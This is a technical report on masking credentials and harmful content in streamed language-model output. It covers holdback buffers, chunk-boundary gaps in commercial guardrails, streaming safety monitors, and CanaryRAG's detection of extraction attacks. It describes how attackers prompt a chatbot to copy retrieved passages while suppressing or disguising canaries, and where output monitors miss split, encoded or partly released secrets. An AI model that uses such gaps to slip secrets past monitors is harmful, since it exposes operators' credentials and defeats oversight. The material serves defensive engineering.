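A private key is harder to mask because it is long. A 2,048-bit RSA key has about 1,700 characters, so the L − 1 rule would delay all prose by more than five seconds. Withholding only text that could be a key would let prose through, but the reader would see nothing for about 11 seconds while the model wrote out a key. Neither delay is necessary, because the opening line, `-----BEGIN PRIVATE KEY-----`, is enough to identify the key. The monitor can withhold text until that line is complete, send a marker in its place, and discard everything up to the closing line.

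If the answer only explains the key format, the closing line may never come, and the monitor would discard the rest of the explanation. So it should also stop discarding at the first line that can't be part of a key.

The same approach works for the connection string `Server=db1;Database=sales;User=reports;Password=Tulip-Anchor-47`. The monitor can send everything through `Password=` and mask the value that follows, up to the next semicolon or line break. GitLab's *Fix log masking* describes similar masking for access tokens, which appear in the log as `glpat-[MASKED]`, so readers can see what kind of secret was there.

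In other connection strings, the marker that identifies a password comes after it. In `postgres://reports:Tulip-Anchor-47@db1/sales`, the `@` shows that the text before it is a login. Without the `@`, the text after the second colon could be a harmless port number, as in `postgres://db1:5432/sales`. The monitor has to withhold that text until it reaches the `@` or a character that rules out a password.

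Johansson's *Add streaming-aware guardrails that can buffer and evaluate content in real-time* proposes a general version for Drupal, a content management system. Each rule would have a start pattern and a stop pattern. The software would withhold everything from the start pattern to the stop pattern, or to the end of the answer if no stop pattern appears, and then release, suppress or rewrite it. Other text would pass without delay. However, the software would compare each chunk with the start patterns, so a start pattern split between two chunks could get through. Detecting split start patterns would also require a short holdback.

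### When a possible match keeps growing

A monitor needs a limit on how much text it holds, because one very long match could otherwise use up its memory, and a rule for what to do at that limit. Sending the held text is the worst choice because it leaks any secret longer than the limit. Masking the held text and discarding what follows until the match ends is safer, although it can destroy harmless text.

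GitLab's log masker had a buffer of about 4 kilobytes, and longer secrets caused an error that cut logs short and made jobs fail. *Fix trace short writes when large masks are configured* removed the error, but the end of a secret over 4,096 bytes could still appear in the log. The developers accepted this because the previous version had leaked such secrets in full.

The later replacement counts how many characters of a known secret have matched so far, so it doesn't need the buffer. If the match fails, the program writes that many characters back from the start of the secret. This works only for secrets the operator already holds. A pattern such as "at least 20 letters or digits" doesn't specify which characters arrived, so the program has to store them.

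### A working design with a 128-byte holdback

Netresearch's *ADR-088* (2026) is a design record for a company's language model software for TYPO3, another content management system. The software already scanned each streamed answer after it had ended, which meant that it could record a leaked key but not hide it. In July 2026 Netresearch added masking during the stream:

1. The software adds each new chunk to the raw text of the answer.
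2. It masks the raw text again from the beginning.
3. It sends any masked text it has not sent yet, except for the last 128 bytes.
4. When the answer ends, it sends the rest.

If the software adds each new chunk to the raw text rather than the masked text, it can find the whole key and replace it with one marker. Suppose a key arrives as `sk-abcdef012` and then `3456789`, and the rule needs at least eight characters after the prefix. The first part is already long enough, so the software changes it to `sk-***`. Adding the next chunk to that masked text would produce `sk-***3456789`. The rule does not allow asterisks in a key, so it would no longer match, and the software would send `3456789` unmasked.

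The holdback can therefore be much shorter than the longest key. Once enough of a key has arrived to match a pattern, the software replaces it with the same marker no matter how many more characters follow. The holdback needs to cover only the minimum length for a match, which Netresearch's patterns reach well within 128 bytes. A byte is one character of plain English text, so holding back 128 bytes delays the text by about 0.4 seconds at the assumed speed. An answer shorter than 128 bytes arrives all at once. The software adds no delay if the operator has not set up a masking rule.

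Scanning the whole answer again for every chunk takes more and more computation as the answer grows. A 40,000-character answer that arrives in four-character chunks would require scanning about 200 million characters. The first version stopped masking after 50 kilobytes, which a model would reach after about 160 seconds of prose. It sent the rest unmasked, so any key beyond that point would have leaked.

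An update the next day replaced this with a sliding window. The software discards old text only at a point where masking the two sides separately gives the same result as masking them together, so it doesn't cut a recognised secret in half. It also avoids splitting a character that takes several bytes, such as an accented letter.

Netresearch lists several limits:

- Part of a credential can leak if its prefix or parameter name alone is longer than the holdback.
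- If a single match exceeds 1 megabyte and has no safe place to cut, the software drops the middle of it. This loses data but does not reveal the secret.
- The marker must contain characters that the pattern does not allow in a key. A new masking rule that breaks this condition could cause leaks.
- A rule that rejects the whole answer can't work on a stream, because some of the text has already gone out.

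The design covers common kinds of secret, including `sk-` keys, access tokens that follow the word "Bearer" and credentials in web addresses. Netresearch supports its reasoning with a randomised test, but gives no leak rate from real traffic.

### A sliding window that stops the answer

*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes CanaryRAG, which uses a window to stop an answer instead of masking part of it. CanaryRAG protects a company's documents when a chatbot can search them. The chatbot's software adds relevant passages to the context, and an attacker may try to make the model copy them out. CanaryRAG inserts random strings, called canaries, into these passages. The canaries have no use in a normal answer, so finding one in the output is strong evidence of copying.

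The system divides the answer into buffers at least as long as the longest canary, measured in tokens. It sends a buffer only after searching it together with the next one and finding no canary. If it finds one, it stops the answer. When the buffers are full, a canary that starts in one buffer ends no later than the next, so the search covers all of it. With 20-token buffers, each token would be delayed by 20 to 40 tokens, or a quarter to half a second at 80 tokens per second.

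CanaryRAG also runs a second model on each request, with an added instruction to reproduce the canaries. If too few canaries appear, the system raises an alarm, because the user's request probably contains instructions that suppress or disguise them. The table shows the share of attacks detected in a test with a medical chatbot.

| Attack | Canary search alone | With the second model |
|---|---|---|
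| Ordinary request to copy the passages | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Request to copy them without the canaries | 51.8% | 94.1% |
| Request to copy them in a disguised form | 23.4% | 95.6% |

Across three chatbots, false alarms affected at most 0.15 percent of ordinary questions. The system used 1.90 times as much computation as an undefended chatbot, but total response times were similar. Total time is a poor measure of a holdback's effect, though, because the system sends the last text as soon as the answer ends. A user would notice the delay before the first words, which total time doesn't show.

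The 23.4 percent figure should concern anyone who masks keys, because a window catches a key split between chunks but not one that the model has encoded, reversed or spaced out. Undoing such changes before the search also affects how much text the monitor has to withhold. If the model puts a space between the identifier's characters, its 20 characters take up 39. A monitor that removes the spaces before searching has to count its 19 withheld characters after removing them, or the start of the identifier will be on the screen before the monitor finds a match.

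### Testing every split

An engineer can test every way of splitting a short secret. The AWS identifier can be split into two pieces in 19 ways, and into any number of pieces in 2¹⁹, or 524,288, ways, which is few enough for a computer to try them all. For each split, the test should put harmless text around the secret, feed the pieces to the monitor and join everything the monitor sends. The result should match what the detector produces when it masks the full text at once. Any difference means the monitor has leaked, lost or repeated some characters.

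Netresearch's randomised test makes this comparison. Walker's *Trace improvements* describes a similar GitLab test that places the boundaries arbitrarily. GitLab also uses fuzz testing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs to look for failures. Its developers expected a fuzz test to catch faults like the one with the 4-kilobyte buffer. The tests should include secrets just below and just above every size limit in the software.

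Some faults appear only in particular situations:

- **Secrets added during an answer.** Buildkite's masker does not compare a newly added secret with text that is already in its buffer. If the first half of the secret has arrived by then, the masker will miss it.
- **Damage to harmless output.** GitLab's masker once broke up progress messages, but only in jobs that had secrets to hide. Tests with masking switched off would not have found this.
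- **Answers that end early.** Comparing the joined output with the masked full text won't reveal the problem with the 38-character token, because a detector that needs all 40 characters misses it both times. The test has to search for the fragment directly.

The comparison also can't reveal a format that the detector doesn't recognise, so the tester should run canaries through the complete product as well, including any component after the monitor that might handle the text differently:

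1. The tester plants a new canary in the context, for example in a file that the assistant will read.
2. The tester asks the assistant to output it.
3. Test software records the text before the monitor and everything the client receives, including tool calls.
4. The test software joins the chunks and searches for the canary and for fragments of it, such as any eight characters in a row.

A trial should count only if the canary appears in the model's output before the monitor processes it. Otherwise the monitor had nothing to catch, perhaps because the model didn't repeat the canary.

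### What a run without leaks proves

The 3/n bound on false alarms applies to leaks as well. To see where it comes from, suppose the monitor leaks a secret with probability p in each trial. The probability of seeing no leaks in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

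p ≈ 3/n

The upper bound on the leak rate is about 1 percent after 300 trials without a leak, and about 0.1 percent after 3,000. If a service produces 100 replies a day that contain a secret, a rate of 0.1 percent would still mean one leak every ten days.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, recommends this formula for samples of more than 30. It also warns that finding no harm does not prove a treatment harmless, and asks how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. Similarly, a search for complete canaries would record no leak even if 38 of a canary's 40 characters got through.

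The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Splitting one key in 524,288 ways tests the handling of chunk boundaries very well, but 3/524,288 is not an upper bound on the leak rate in real use, because every trial uses the same key and format. To bound that rate, the tester should draw the kinds of secret, their positions and the surrounding text at random from cases like those in real traffic. If a trial reveals a leak and an engineer fixes it, the trial count should restart from zero, since the earlier trials tested different software.

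## Deciding whether to check text before or after it is released

A holdback keeps a key off the screen only if the monitor scans the text before the client receives it, which is called check-first. Many products can instead work release-first, sending text immediately and scanning it in parallel or afterwards. An operator can also turn streaming off, scan the finished answer and send it in one piece.

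The table shows how long each option delays the first words of a 1,000-token answer at the assumed 80 tokens per second. The scanner's running time adds to these delays.

| Setting | Added delay | Secrets that can reach the client |
|---|---|---|
| Release-first | None | Any that the model writes before the monitor stops it |
| Check-first, 39-character holdback | 0.12 seconds | Those the scanner doesn't recognise |
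| Check-first, 200-token chunks | 2.5 seconds | Those the scanner doesn't recognise, and some that cross a chunk boundary |
| No streaming | 12.5 seconds | Those the scanner doesn't recognise |

Commercial products mostly collect text in large chunks because their classifiers need a whole passage to judge whether it is harmful. A credential scanner can work with a few dozen characters, so the trade-off between speed and safety is much milder for credentials than for the harmful content these products were designed to catch.

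### What the products do by default

The defaults below come from AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, Microsoft's *Content streaming*, NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* and OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*.

| Product | Default | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Check-first | Release-first, without masking |
| Azure OpenAI | Check-first | Release-first, with a signal within about 1,000 characters |
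| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | Release-first, once the operator enables streaming | Check-first |
| OpenAI Guardrails | No streaming | Release-first |

Amazon's asynchronous mode sends each chunk of text immediately, scans it in the background and blocks later chunks once it finds a problem. This mode can't mask sensitive information, because a filter can only replace text that it hasn't sent yet. An operator who switches to asynchronous mode for speed therefore loses masking.

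Microsoft's equivalent, the Asynchronous Filter, sends text token by token, then sends messages marking which text it has checked. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for the lyrics of a Beatles song, and the message reporting the violation covers characters 65 to 1,056, counted from the start of the prompt. A thousand characters take about three seconds to generate and could hold 25 GitHub access tokens. Microsoft recommends that the client application remove the marked text from the screen. A company can build that into its own chat window, but it doesn't help if a script has already used the text.

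Microsoft (2023) at first offered this filter only to customers whose applications it approved. Now any customer can turn it on, and some developers do so only because the default feels slow. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a developer toolkit, passes on users' advice to switch to the asynchronous filter when text arrives slowly and in big chunks. Switching to fix a jerky display also changes what the filter can prevent.

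Microsoft suggests the default filter for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and the asynchronous filter for internal development tools. That is reasonable for hate speech or violence, which are unlikely to be a problem for a team of programmers. For credentials, the reverse is closer to right, because internal development tools read the files where keys are kept.

OpenAI's library checks the user's input first. If the developer turns streaming on, the library checks the output while sending it to the user, and OpenAI warns that violating content may appear briefly. Removing the content quickly reduces the harm from an insult but makes little difference for a leaked key.

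Other products don't check outputs for credentials unless the operator arranges it. Anthropic's streaming classifiers are always on and can end a response with a refusal, but they detect violations of Anthropic's policies, such as help with cyberattacks, and a customer's database password is not a policy violation. Kong, a gateway that can send traffic to Amazon's guardrails, checks only inputs by default, according to Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*. An operator can extend the check to outputs and choose how many tokens to collect before each one. If the operator chooses 50 tokens, a 1,000-token answer requires 20 calls to Amazon, and collecting the tokens for each call takes about 0.6 seconds.

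### Keys that cross a chunk boundary

NeMo Guardrails is the easiest of these products to analyse, because NVIDIA documents which tokens each scan covers. By default, it scans output in chunks of 200 tokens, which take 2.5 seconds to generate. Each later scan also includes the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, so the first scan covers tokens 1 to 200 and the second covers tokens 151 to 400.

Suppose a 54-token key starts 52 tokens before the boundary, at token 149, and ends at token 202. The first scan misses its last two tokens, and the second misses its first two. A rule that matches only complete keys finds nothing in either scan, so the client receives the whole key even if the operator checks text before releasing it.

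With 50 tokens carried over, any key of up to 51 tokens fits entirely within at least one scan. A 54-token key is missed at three of the 200 starting positions, or 1.5 percent of the time. A GitHub access token is 27 to 36 tokens long at the ratios measured for real secrets, so the default settings would always detect it. NVIDIA's sample settings for low latency use chunks of 50 tokens and carry over only 20, so a rule that needs the whole GitHub token would miss it at 6 to 15 of every 50 starting positions, or 12 to 30 percent of the time.

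The operator should therefore carry over at least as many tokens as the longest secret contains, counted with the model's own tokenizer. NVIDIA's sample settings for safety carry over 75 tokens and check text before releasing it, but their 300-token chunks delay the first words by 3.75 seconds. Using 100-token chunks with the same carryover would cut the delay to 1.25 seconds but require three times as many scans.

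Even a generous overlap can let part of a key leak, because NeMo has already sent the carried-over tokens when it scans them again. If a 30-token key starts 28 tokens before a boundary, the first scan finds no complete key and the software releases those 28 tokens. The second scan finds the key and stops the answer, but this withholds only the last two tokens of the key. A 30-token key crosses a boundary from 29 of 200 starting positions, so about one in seven such keys would partly leak. NVIDIA's statement that users never see blocked content in check-first mode is therefore true only of the new tokens in the chunk that triggers the block.

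Amazon and Microsoft do not document what their filters carry over or withhold between chunks. The split tests described for stream monitors would show whether their default modes have the same gap. With any of these products, an operator can close the gap by placing a separate credential masker with a proper holdback between the guardrail and the client.

### Monitors trained to judge unfinished text

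Harmful content has no prefix or checksum, so most products use trained classifiers to find it. These classifiers are usually trained on complete answers and do worse on incomplete ones. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier called Streaming Content Monitor (SCM) to check answers still in progress.

They first needed training data that showed which words in a harmful answer were harmful. They started with about 43,600 answers labelled as harmful or benign, had a language model label every sentence, and kept the 29,000 answers whose sentence labels agreed with the overall label. In each harmful sentence, they marked content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful, and function words such as prepositions as benign. This rule is crude, but the two more sophisticated methods they tried gave worse labels.

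SCM reads the user's prompt and the answer so far, and gives each new token a score for harmfulness. During training, it also had a second output that judged the whole answer after the last token. Training minimised the combined error

L = α L_tok + (1 − α) L_hol + β L_logic

where L_tok is the error on single tokens, L_hol is the error on whole answers, and α and β set the weights. The last term penalises the model for calling an answer harmful without finding a harmful token in it. If h is the score for the whole answer and t is the highest score of any token, then

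L_logic = −ln(1 − h + h × t)

Suppose h is 0.9. Raising the highest token score from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the expression in brackets from 0.19 to 0.91 and cuts the penalty from 1.66 to 0.09. The model therefore learns to recognise from single tokens where an answer is heading. Li and colleagues removed the second output after training, so SCM needs only the tokens that have already arrived.

SCM stops the answer after it has flagged k tokens. With a larger k, it raises fewer false alarms but misses more harmful answers. As k rose from 1 to 10, precision increased from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91.

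The table compares SCM with ordinary classifiers built on the same models. The scores are F1 averaged over harmful and benign answers.

| Size of the model | Ordinary classifier, complete answers | Ordinary classifier, unfinished answers | SCM, unfinished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

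Training on unfinished text helped. The largest ordinary classifier wrongly stopped 37 percent of benign in-progress answers, compared with 2.3 percent for SCM. SCM stopped harmful answers after an average of 18 percent of their text, and it stopped more than 80 percent of them within the first 30 percent of their tokens.

Later tests of SCM were less favourable. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 answers and found that SCM often stopped an answer before any unsafe text appeared. The 18 percent average may therefore partly reflect SCM stopping too early. On three other collections of answers, the 7-billion-parameter SCM had an average F1 of 74.5 for unsafe content, compared with 97.2 on its own test data.

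### Later designs and their costs

Fang and colleagues do not use labels for individual words. They start with a classifier trained on complete answers and apply a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state into many separate features. They compare how strongly each feature responds to safe and unsafe sample answers, and keep the features whose responses differ most, typically 32. Their method, NExT-Guard, then computes a weighted sum of these features at every token and stops the answer if the sum is too high.

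Its average F1 on the three collections was 84.3, compared with 77.0 for the best streaming competitor. Nearly all of the advantage came from one collection, where it scored 88.8 against 63.7. It was about level on the second and slightly worse on the third.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks whole sentences instead of tokens. It withholds each sentence until a classifier approves it, while the model writes the next one. Across five test collections, it caught 90.5 percent of unsafe answers within two sentences. It also flagged 7.41 percent of safe answers, which is far too many for a service where nearly every answer is safe.

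Checking each sentence before releasing it can add little delay. In a simulation with 16 sentences of about 10 tokens, each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check delayed the end of the answer by 576 milliseconds. Running each check while the model wrote the next sentence delayed it by only 36 milliseconds, because at speeds up to 160 tokens per second the check finished before the next sentence did. The reader also has to wait for the first sentence, which takes about 0.16 seconds at 80 tokens per second, including the check.

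*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to reduce false alarms. A monitor may stop an answer at the words "how to overdose" when the rest would have discussed preventing overdoses. When FreoStream's first monitor flags a token, a second one predicts how the answer will continue and reasons about whether the full answer would be safe. The system stops the answer only if both monitors judge it unsafe.

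With GPT-4o as the protected model, the share of answers to sensitive but harmless requests that were wrongly blocked fell from 28.4 to 7.2 percent. Attacks designed to get harmful answers succeeded 12.5 percent of the time, down from 17.2 percent, mostly because Wang and colleagues had also trained the first monitor better. The protected model keeps generating while the second monitor reasons, so FreoStream gains accuracy by deciding later.

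All of these monitors need computing time. In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) measured how much for a small model serving one user on a single graphics card. They compared a separate guard model, a probe (a small classifier that reads the main model's internal state) and their own design, ToRA, which runs a lightly modified copy of the model's upper layers alongside the original.

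| Monitor | Added time per token | Unsafe answers caught, 5% false alarms | Unsafe answers caught, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guard model | 85.9% | 84.7% | 61.0% |
| Probe | 1.6% | 71.8% | 48.5% |
| ToRA | 3.5% | 83.6% | 59.5% |

The last column matters most for a busy service, where even a 1 percent false-alarm rate is high. At that rate, the best monitor missed almost four in ten unsafe answers.

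### What carries over to credentials

These timing methods suit credential monitoring well. A monitor can scan one stretch of text while the model writes the next, as SentGuard does, and can request a second check before it stops a response, as FreoStream does. It should withhold the suspicious string until the second check is complete.

Stopping a response early helps much less with leaked secrets than with harmful answers. A harmful answer usually does its damage over many sentences, so stopping it after 18 percent prevents most of the damage, but a key can be complete within half a second, and stopping after that protects only what would have followed. Even the fastest monitor in the test by Zibakhsh and colleagues typically raised its alarm five tokens after the unsafe text began. Waiting for ten flagged tokens, which can be sensible for SCM, would release a third of a GitHub access token.

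Some shortcuts also depend on harm being spread across the text. *PGuard* (2026) can save computing time by scoring only some of the tokens, because safety risks typically show in phrases or passages. It could miss a short key that falls between two scored tokens. SentGuard divides text at punctuation, and some access tokens contain full stops, so it might approve and release the first part of such a token before the rest arrives.

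The monitors' trained judgement transfers least to detecting secrets. SCM learned to associate certain nouns and verbs with harm, which doesn't help it detect a string of 36 random characters. FreoStream's second monitor can estimate where a sentence about medicine is heading, but the start of a random key gives no basis for predicting the rest.

*PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) describes a streaming monitor built specifically for credentials. At each token, the monitor combines 16 signals into a risk score, then lets the token through, masks it or stops the answer depending on the score. Some signals come from the text, such as a string that looks like an identifier, and others come from the model's token probabilities. When a model starts copying a key, it gives one token a very high probability at each step, much as models did with the memorised keys that Nie and colleagues studied.

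PRISM was tested on 2,000 artificial tasks in which four agents worked in sequence with access to files containing secrets. Without protection, 71.2 percent of the tasks leaked a secret. The scanner detect-secrets reduced this to 43.3 percent, the best competing method to 15.0 percent, and PRISM to zero.

The paper reports no leaks for PRISM but a recall of only 0.712, apparently because it calculated recall as a share of all tasks, including those where nothing would have leaked. For nearly every method, recall and the remaining leak rate add up to 71.2 percent, so 0.712 appears to be the highest possible recall and does not mean that PRISM missed 29 percent of the leaks.

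The result is weaker than it looks. The test counted a leak only when the final output contained a complete secret, so it did not measure fragments that passed before the risk score rose. PRISM also compares the finished output with hashed pieces of the secrets it is protecting, so part of its success may come from matching known values. All the methods, including crude ones, had a precision of 1.000, which suggests that the harmless text in the test was too easy to classify.

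Many hosted models do not return token probabilities. When PRISM ran without them, secrets leaked in 1.4 percent of a smaller set of tasks, so the text alone provided most of the protection. This supports starting with pattern matching and known-secret matching, and adding trained signals to them.

### The case for releasing first

Readers notice how much sooner text appears with release-first streaming. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports a test of 20 requests to GPT-4o in which the first text appeared after an average of 0.55 seconds with release-first streaming and 3.68 seconds without streaming. The wait also varied much less with streaming. The test did not include check-first streaming, so it does not show how much delay a short holdback would add.

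Releasing text before checking it can also mean fewer interrupted replies. The monitor can wait for more text before deciding, and a later sentence may show that a suspicious string is a sample from the documentation. If the scanner is slow or down, the conversation can continue, whereas a check-first system has to pause or send unchecked text.

In some cases, checking text before release does little to protect anyone. Masking an access token that a developer has just pasted in would break her script and hide only a value she already has. A public chatbot with no secrets in its context can leak only memorised keys, which are rare and often already public. An alert after release is still useful in both cases, because someone can then replace the exposed key.

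These arguments are strongest for slow classifiers that judge meaning and weak for a pattern matcher that delays prose by about a tenth of a second. An operator can use both orders, releasing text before the harmful-content classifier has checked it but only after a separate masker has checked every character for credentials.

### Settings for different deployments

| Deployment | Suitable setting for credential checks |
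|---|---|
| Public chatbot with no secrets in its context | Release-first with alarms is acceptable, and a short holdback is better |
| Internal assistant that reads company files or settings | Check-first, with a holdback and masking |
| Coding assistant for one developer | Check-first for company secrets, with an exception for keys the developer has just pasted |
| Agent that runs commands or calls tools | No streaming into the tool |
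| Emails, reports and overnight jobs | No streaming |

The exception for pasted keys should not apply where the assistant can share the conversation or save it to a common memory.

An agent's tool calls need the strictest checks, because a program may act on them at once. The software should scan the complete command before running it. The delay does little harm, since nobody is reading the command as it is generated. Blocking every call that contains a key would stop some legitimate ones, so the scanner also has to check whether the key is going to the service that issued it.

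To follow these recommendations in Amazon Bedrock and Azure OpenAI, the operator leaves the default in place for anything sensitive. In NeMo Guardrails, the operator has to turn `stream_first` off and add a masker with a holdback. In OpenAI Guardrails, the documented way to check text first is to leave streaming off. None of these settings adds a credential detector. Microsoft's filter, for example, has a category for personal data but none for credentials.

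The operator also has to decide what happens when the scanner fails. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering. The response has the normal success code, and only an error message in the filter results shows that the text was not checked. That may be better than an outage for a public chatbot, but if an assistant has a database password in its context, the operator's own server should look for that error and withhold the answer until another scanner has checked it.

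## Working out what was exposed before the response stopped

When a monitor works release-first, some text always gets out between the alarm and the stop. The amount depends on two numbers:

escaped text = generation speed × delay

The stopping delay runs from when the text meets the alarm condition until the last chunk leaves for the client. It includes the wait for the scanner, the scan, and the time the stop signal takes to reach the server that forwards the text. At 80 tokens per second, a delay of 0.4 seconds lets the server send 32 more tokens. In a random string, that is about 64 characters, which is longer than a 40-character key.

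A detector that matches only complete keys can't protect any part of a key, because the last character has already gone out by the time it matches. The next 64 characters also go out before the response stops, and in a settings file they may belong to the next secret. A detector that triggers on a prefix such as `ghp_` does a little better in principle, because the remaining 36 characters of the GitHub access token haven't gone out yet. But the model writes those in less than a quarter of a second, so the whole delay has to stay below 0.1 seconds to keep half of them off the screen. On a service that generates 1,000 model tokens per second, the limit would be 8 milliseconds.

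Long private keys are an exception. In the usual file format, roughly the first 400 characters of a 2,048-bit RSA key are formatting and numbers that also appear in the public key. A monitor that reacts to the opening line therefore has about 2.5 seconds before anything confidential is output. But the newer Ed25519 keys have only 64 characters between the opening and closing lines, so a whole key could be output in 0.4 seconds.

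The formula is for planning. After a real leak, the investigator should count the characters in the gateway's record of what it sent. The provider's record may be longer because the model can keep generating briefly after the gateway stops forwarding.

### How much of a key is enough

If the issuer chose each character at random, the part of a key that remains hidden has

bits left = hidden characters × log₂(number of possible symbols)

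A 40-character key made from 64 symbols has 6 bits per character, or 240 bits in total. The table shows how long it would take to try every remaining candidate if the visible characters are the first ones in the key. An attacker would need half that time on average.

| Characters shown | Bits left | Candidates | Offline, a billion guesses per second | Online, 10 guesses per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
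| 20 | 120 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | More than 10¹⁹ years | More than 10²⁷ years |
| 30 | 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years | 3.7 billion years |
| 34 | 36 | 69 billion | 69 seconds | 218 years |
| 37 | 18 | 262,144 | Less than a millisecond | 7 hours |

Guessing the rest of a secret is hopeless if only 20 characters were shown, but with 34 shown, the difficulty depends on whether the attacker can test guesses offline. For many API keys, the only test is to send each guess to the issuer, which can limit the number of attempts. Guesses for some other secrets can be tested offline. Amazon's 40-character secret, for example, is used to sign each request, so anyone with a copy of a signed request can compute the signature for each candidate and compare. A stolen database of hashed keys also lets an attacker test guesses offline.

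Counting the missing characters can overstate how much of a secret is still unknown, because some of them may not be random. If a response stops after showing the first 34 of a GitHub access token's 40 characters, the whole token is exposed, because the last six are a checksum that can be computed from the rest. If it stops after 20, about 83 bits remain unknown, rather than the 120 you would get by treating all 20 missing characters as random.

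Passwords that people choose are much weaker. Suppose an attacker guesses that a password consists of two common words and a two-digit number, like `Tulip-Anchor-47`. A list of 10,000 words gives 10 billion such passwords, fewer than the possible values of the last six characters of the random key. If the response stops after `Tulip-An`, and about 100 words on the list begin with "An", only 10,000 candidates are left. At 10 guesses per second, trying them all takes about 17 minutes. If any part of such a password was visible, the safest course is to treat the whole password as exposed.

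One log may contain the first half of a key and a later answer may contain the second half, so before doing the calculation, the investigator should combine every fragment that the same person could have read.

### Copies that remain after the stop

| Copy | Who can read it | For how long | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen and client memory | The user, anyone watching, browser extensions, recording software | Until the page closes, or longer in a local history | Ask the user, and search the app's local storage |
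| Partial text in the API response | The program that made the request, and whatever receives its output | As long as the application keeps it | Find responses that ended early and read what they contain |
| Later turns of the conversation | The model provider, other agents, a second model used for retries | Until the software removes the text from the history | Search later requests for a fragment |
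| Gateway and tracing logs | Engineers, support staff, monitoring companies | As the operator has set, often weeks or months | Search both requests and answers, then the log's access records |
| The provider's records | Authorised staff, and courts | As the contract says, with exceptions | Read the terms for the exact product, and ask the provider |
| Saved transcripts and settings | Anyone with access to the computer, its backups or the repository | Until somebody deletes every copy | Search the agent's folders and the repository's history |
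| Shared links | Anyone with the link, possibly search engines | Until the owner withdraws the link; copies last longer | Review the account's list of shared conversations |
| Tool calls | The service that received the call | As that service decides | Read the agent's record of calls |
| Automatic link fetches | The website in the link, and proxies on the way | As those servers decide | Search browser, proxy and network logs for the address |

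A link can leak a key without anyone clicking it, which is easy to forget. If an answer contains an image link, the client may load the image as soon as the link is complete, and a chat program may fetch a web page to show a preview. Either request sends everything in the address, including any key, to the website's server.

If the secret came from the context, the calculation of remaining bits applies only to people who saw the answer, because the provider and any gateway that logs requests already have the whole key.

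Resuming a stopped response can also restart the leak. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that caused a refusal, or clear the conversation, before they continue. After a dropped connection, though, it tells them to send the partial text back so the model can finish. An application that mistakes a credential monitor's stop for a dropped connection would ask the model to write the rest of the key. That remainder has no prefix and does not match a list of complete secrets, so the monitor may let it through.

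Automatic retries carry a similar risk. Anthropic recommends sending a refused request to another model, which makes sense when a classifier has misjudged a harmless question. An operator who did the same after a credential alarm would send the file containing the key to a second model, which might print the key again. A refused request in a batch also counts as succeeded, so a nightly job can store the partial response with the normal results.

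Log searches can miss responses that a monitor interrupted. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Model Prompt or Completion Containing Credentials*, which Elastic no longer updates, describes a rule that searches Amazon's logs of prompts and answers for several credential formats. The rule runs every 10 minutes and searches the past hour. It matches a GitHub token only if all 36 characters follow the prefix, so it would not find one that the monitor cut off after 30. It also covers only two of the ways programs can call a model on Amazon's service. Each result includes the full prompt and answer, so an alert can contain another copy of the secret.

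Investigators should search for a fragment of the secret, such as eight characters from the middle, to find partial copies and keep the complete value out of the search history. They should also search for encoded forms, since many logs store text in Base64.

How long the provider keeps the text is harder to establish, because retention terms change and differ between a consumer app, an API and the same model on a cloud platform. For example, OpenAI's standard API terms in 2025 allowed the company to keep requests and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse. The relevant terms are those that applied to the product on the day of the leak, including any longer period for text that a safety system flagged. Courts can override these terms. In 2025, a US court made OpenAI preserve deleted ChatGPT conversations for several months as evidence in a copyright case.

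The provider may also hold more than the conversation. Sonar's *your secrets are leaking to ai coding agents* describes how a security researcher captured the traffic of Grok Build, xAI's coding agent. The agent was uploading developers' entire repositories to cloud storage, and the traffic contained, unchanged, an API key and database password that had been planted in an `.env` file. A log of the agent's answers would not have shown this, so planting a canary secret and recording what leaves the computer is a useful test of a new tool.

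### Passwords saved in permission files

In November 2026 the security company Apiiro published a count of secrets in `.claude/settings.local.json`, a file few people would think to check. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs most commands, and if the developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves a rule in this file in the project folder. Some rules describe a general pattern, but others contain the exact command, including any password in it. As Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben*, the model itself may have written that password into the command after reading it in the project's configuration.

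The file is supposed to stay on the developer's computer. Claude Code adds it to a list of files that Git, the version control program, ignores. That list applies only on that computer, so it doesn't help if somebody copies the project to another machine. It also doesn't help if Git was already tracking the file.

Apiiro searched public GitHub from 1 to 3 November. The figures come from iTnews and Cornelißen:

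| What Apiiro counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Public copies of the settings file | 104,185, in 103,617 repositories |
| Copies with at least one secret | 1,122 (1.1%) |
| Different secrets in those copies | 1,379 |
| Additional secrets found only in older versions | 734, in 509 repositories |
| Settings files shared on purpose that contained a secret | 298 |
| Secrets in all file types, including saved agent transcripts | 2,539, in 1,994 repositories |

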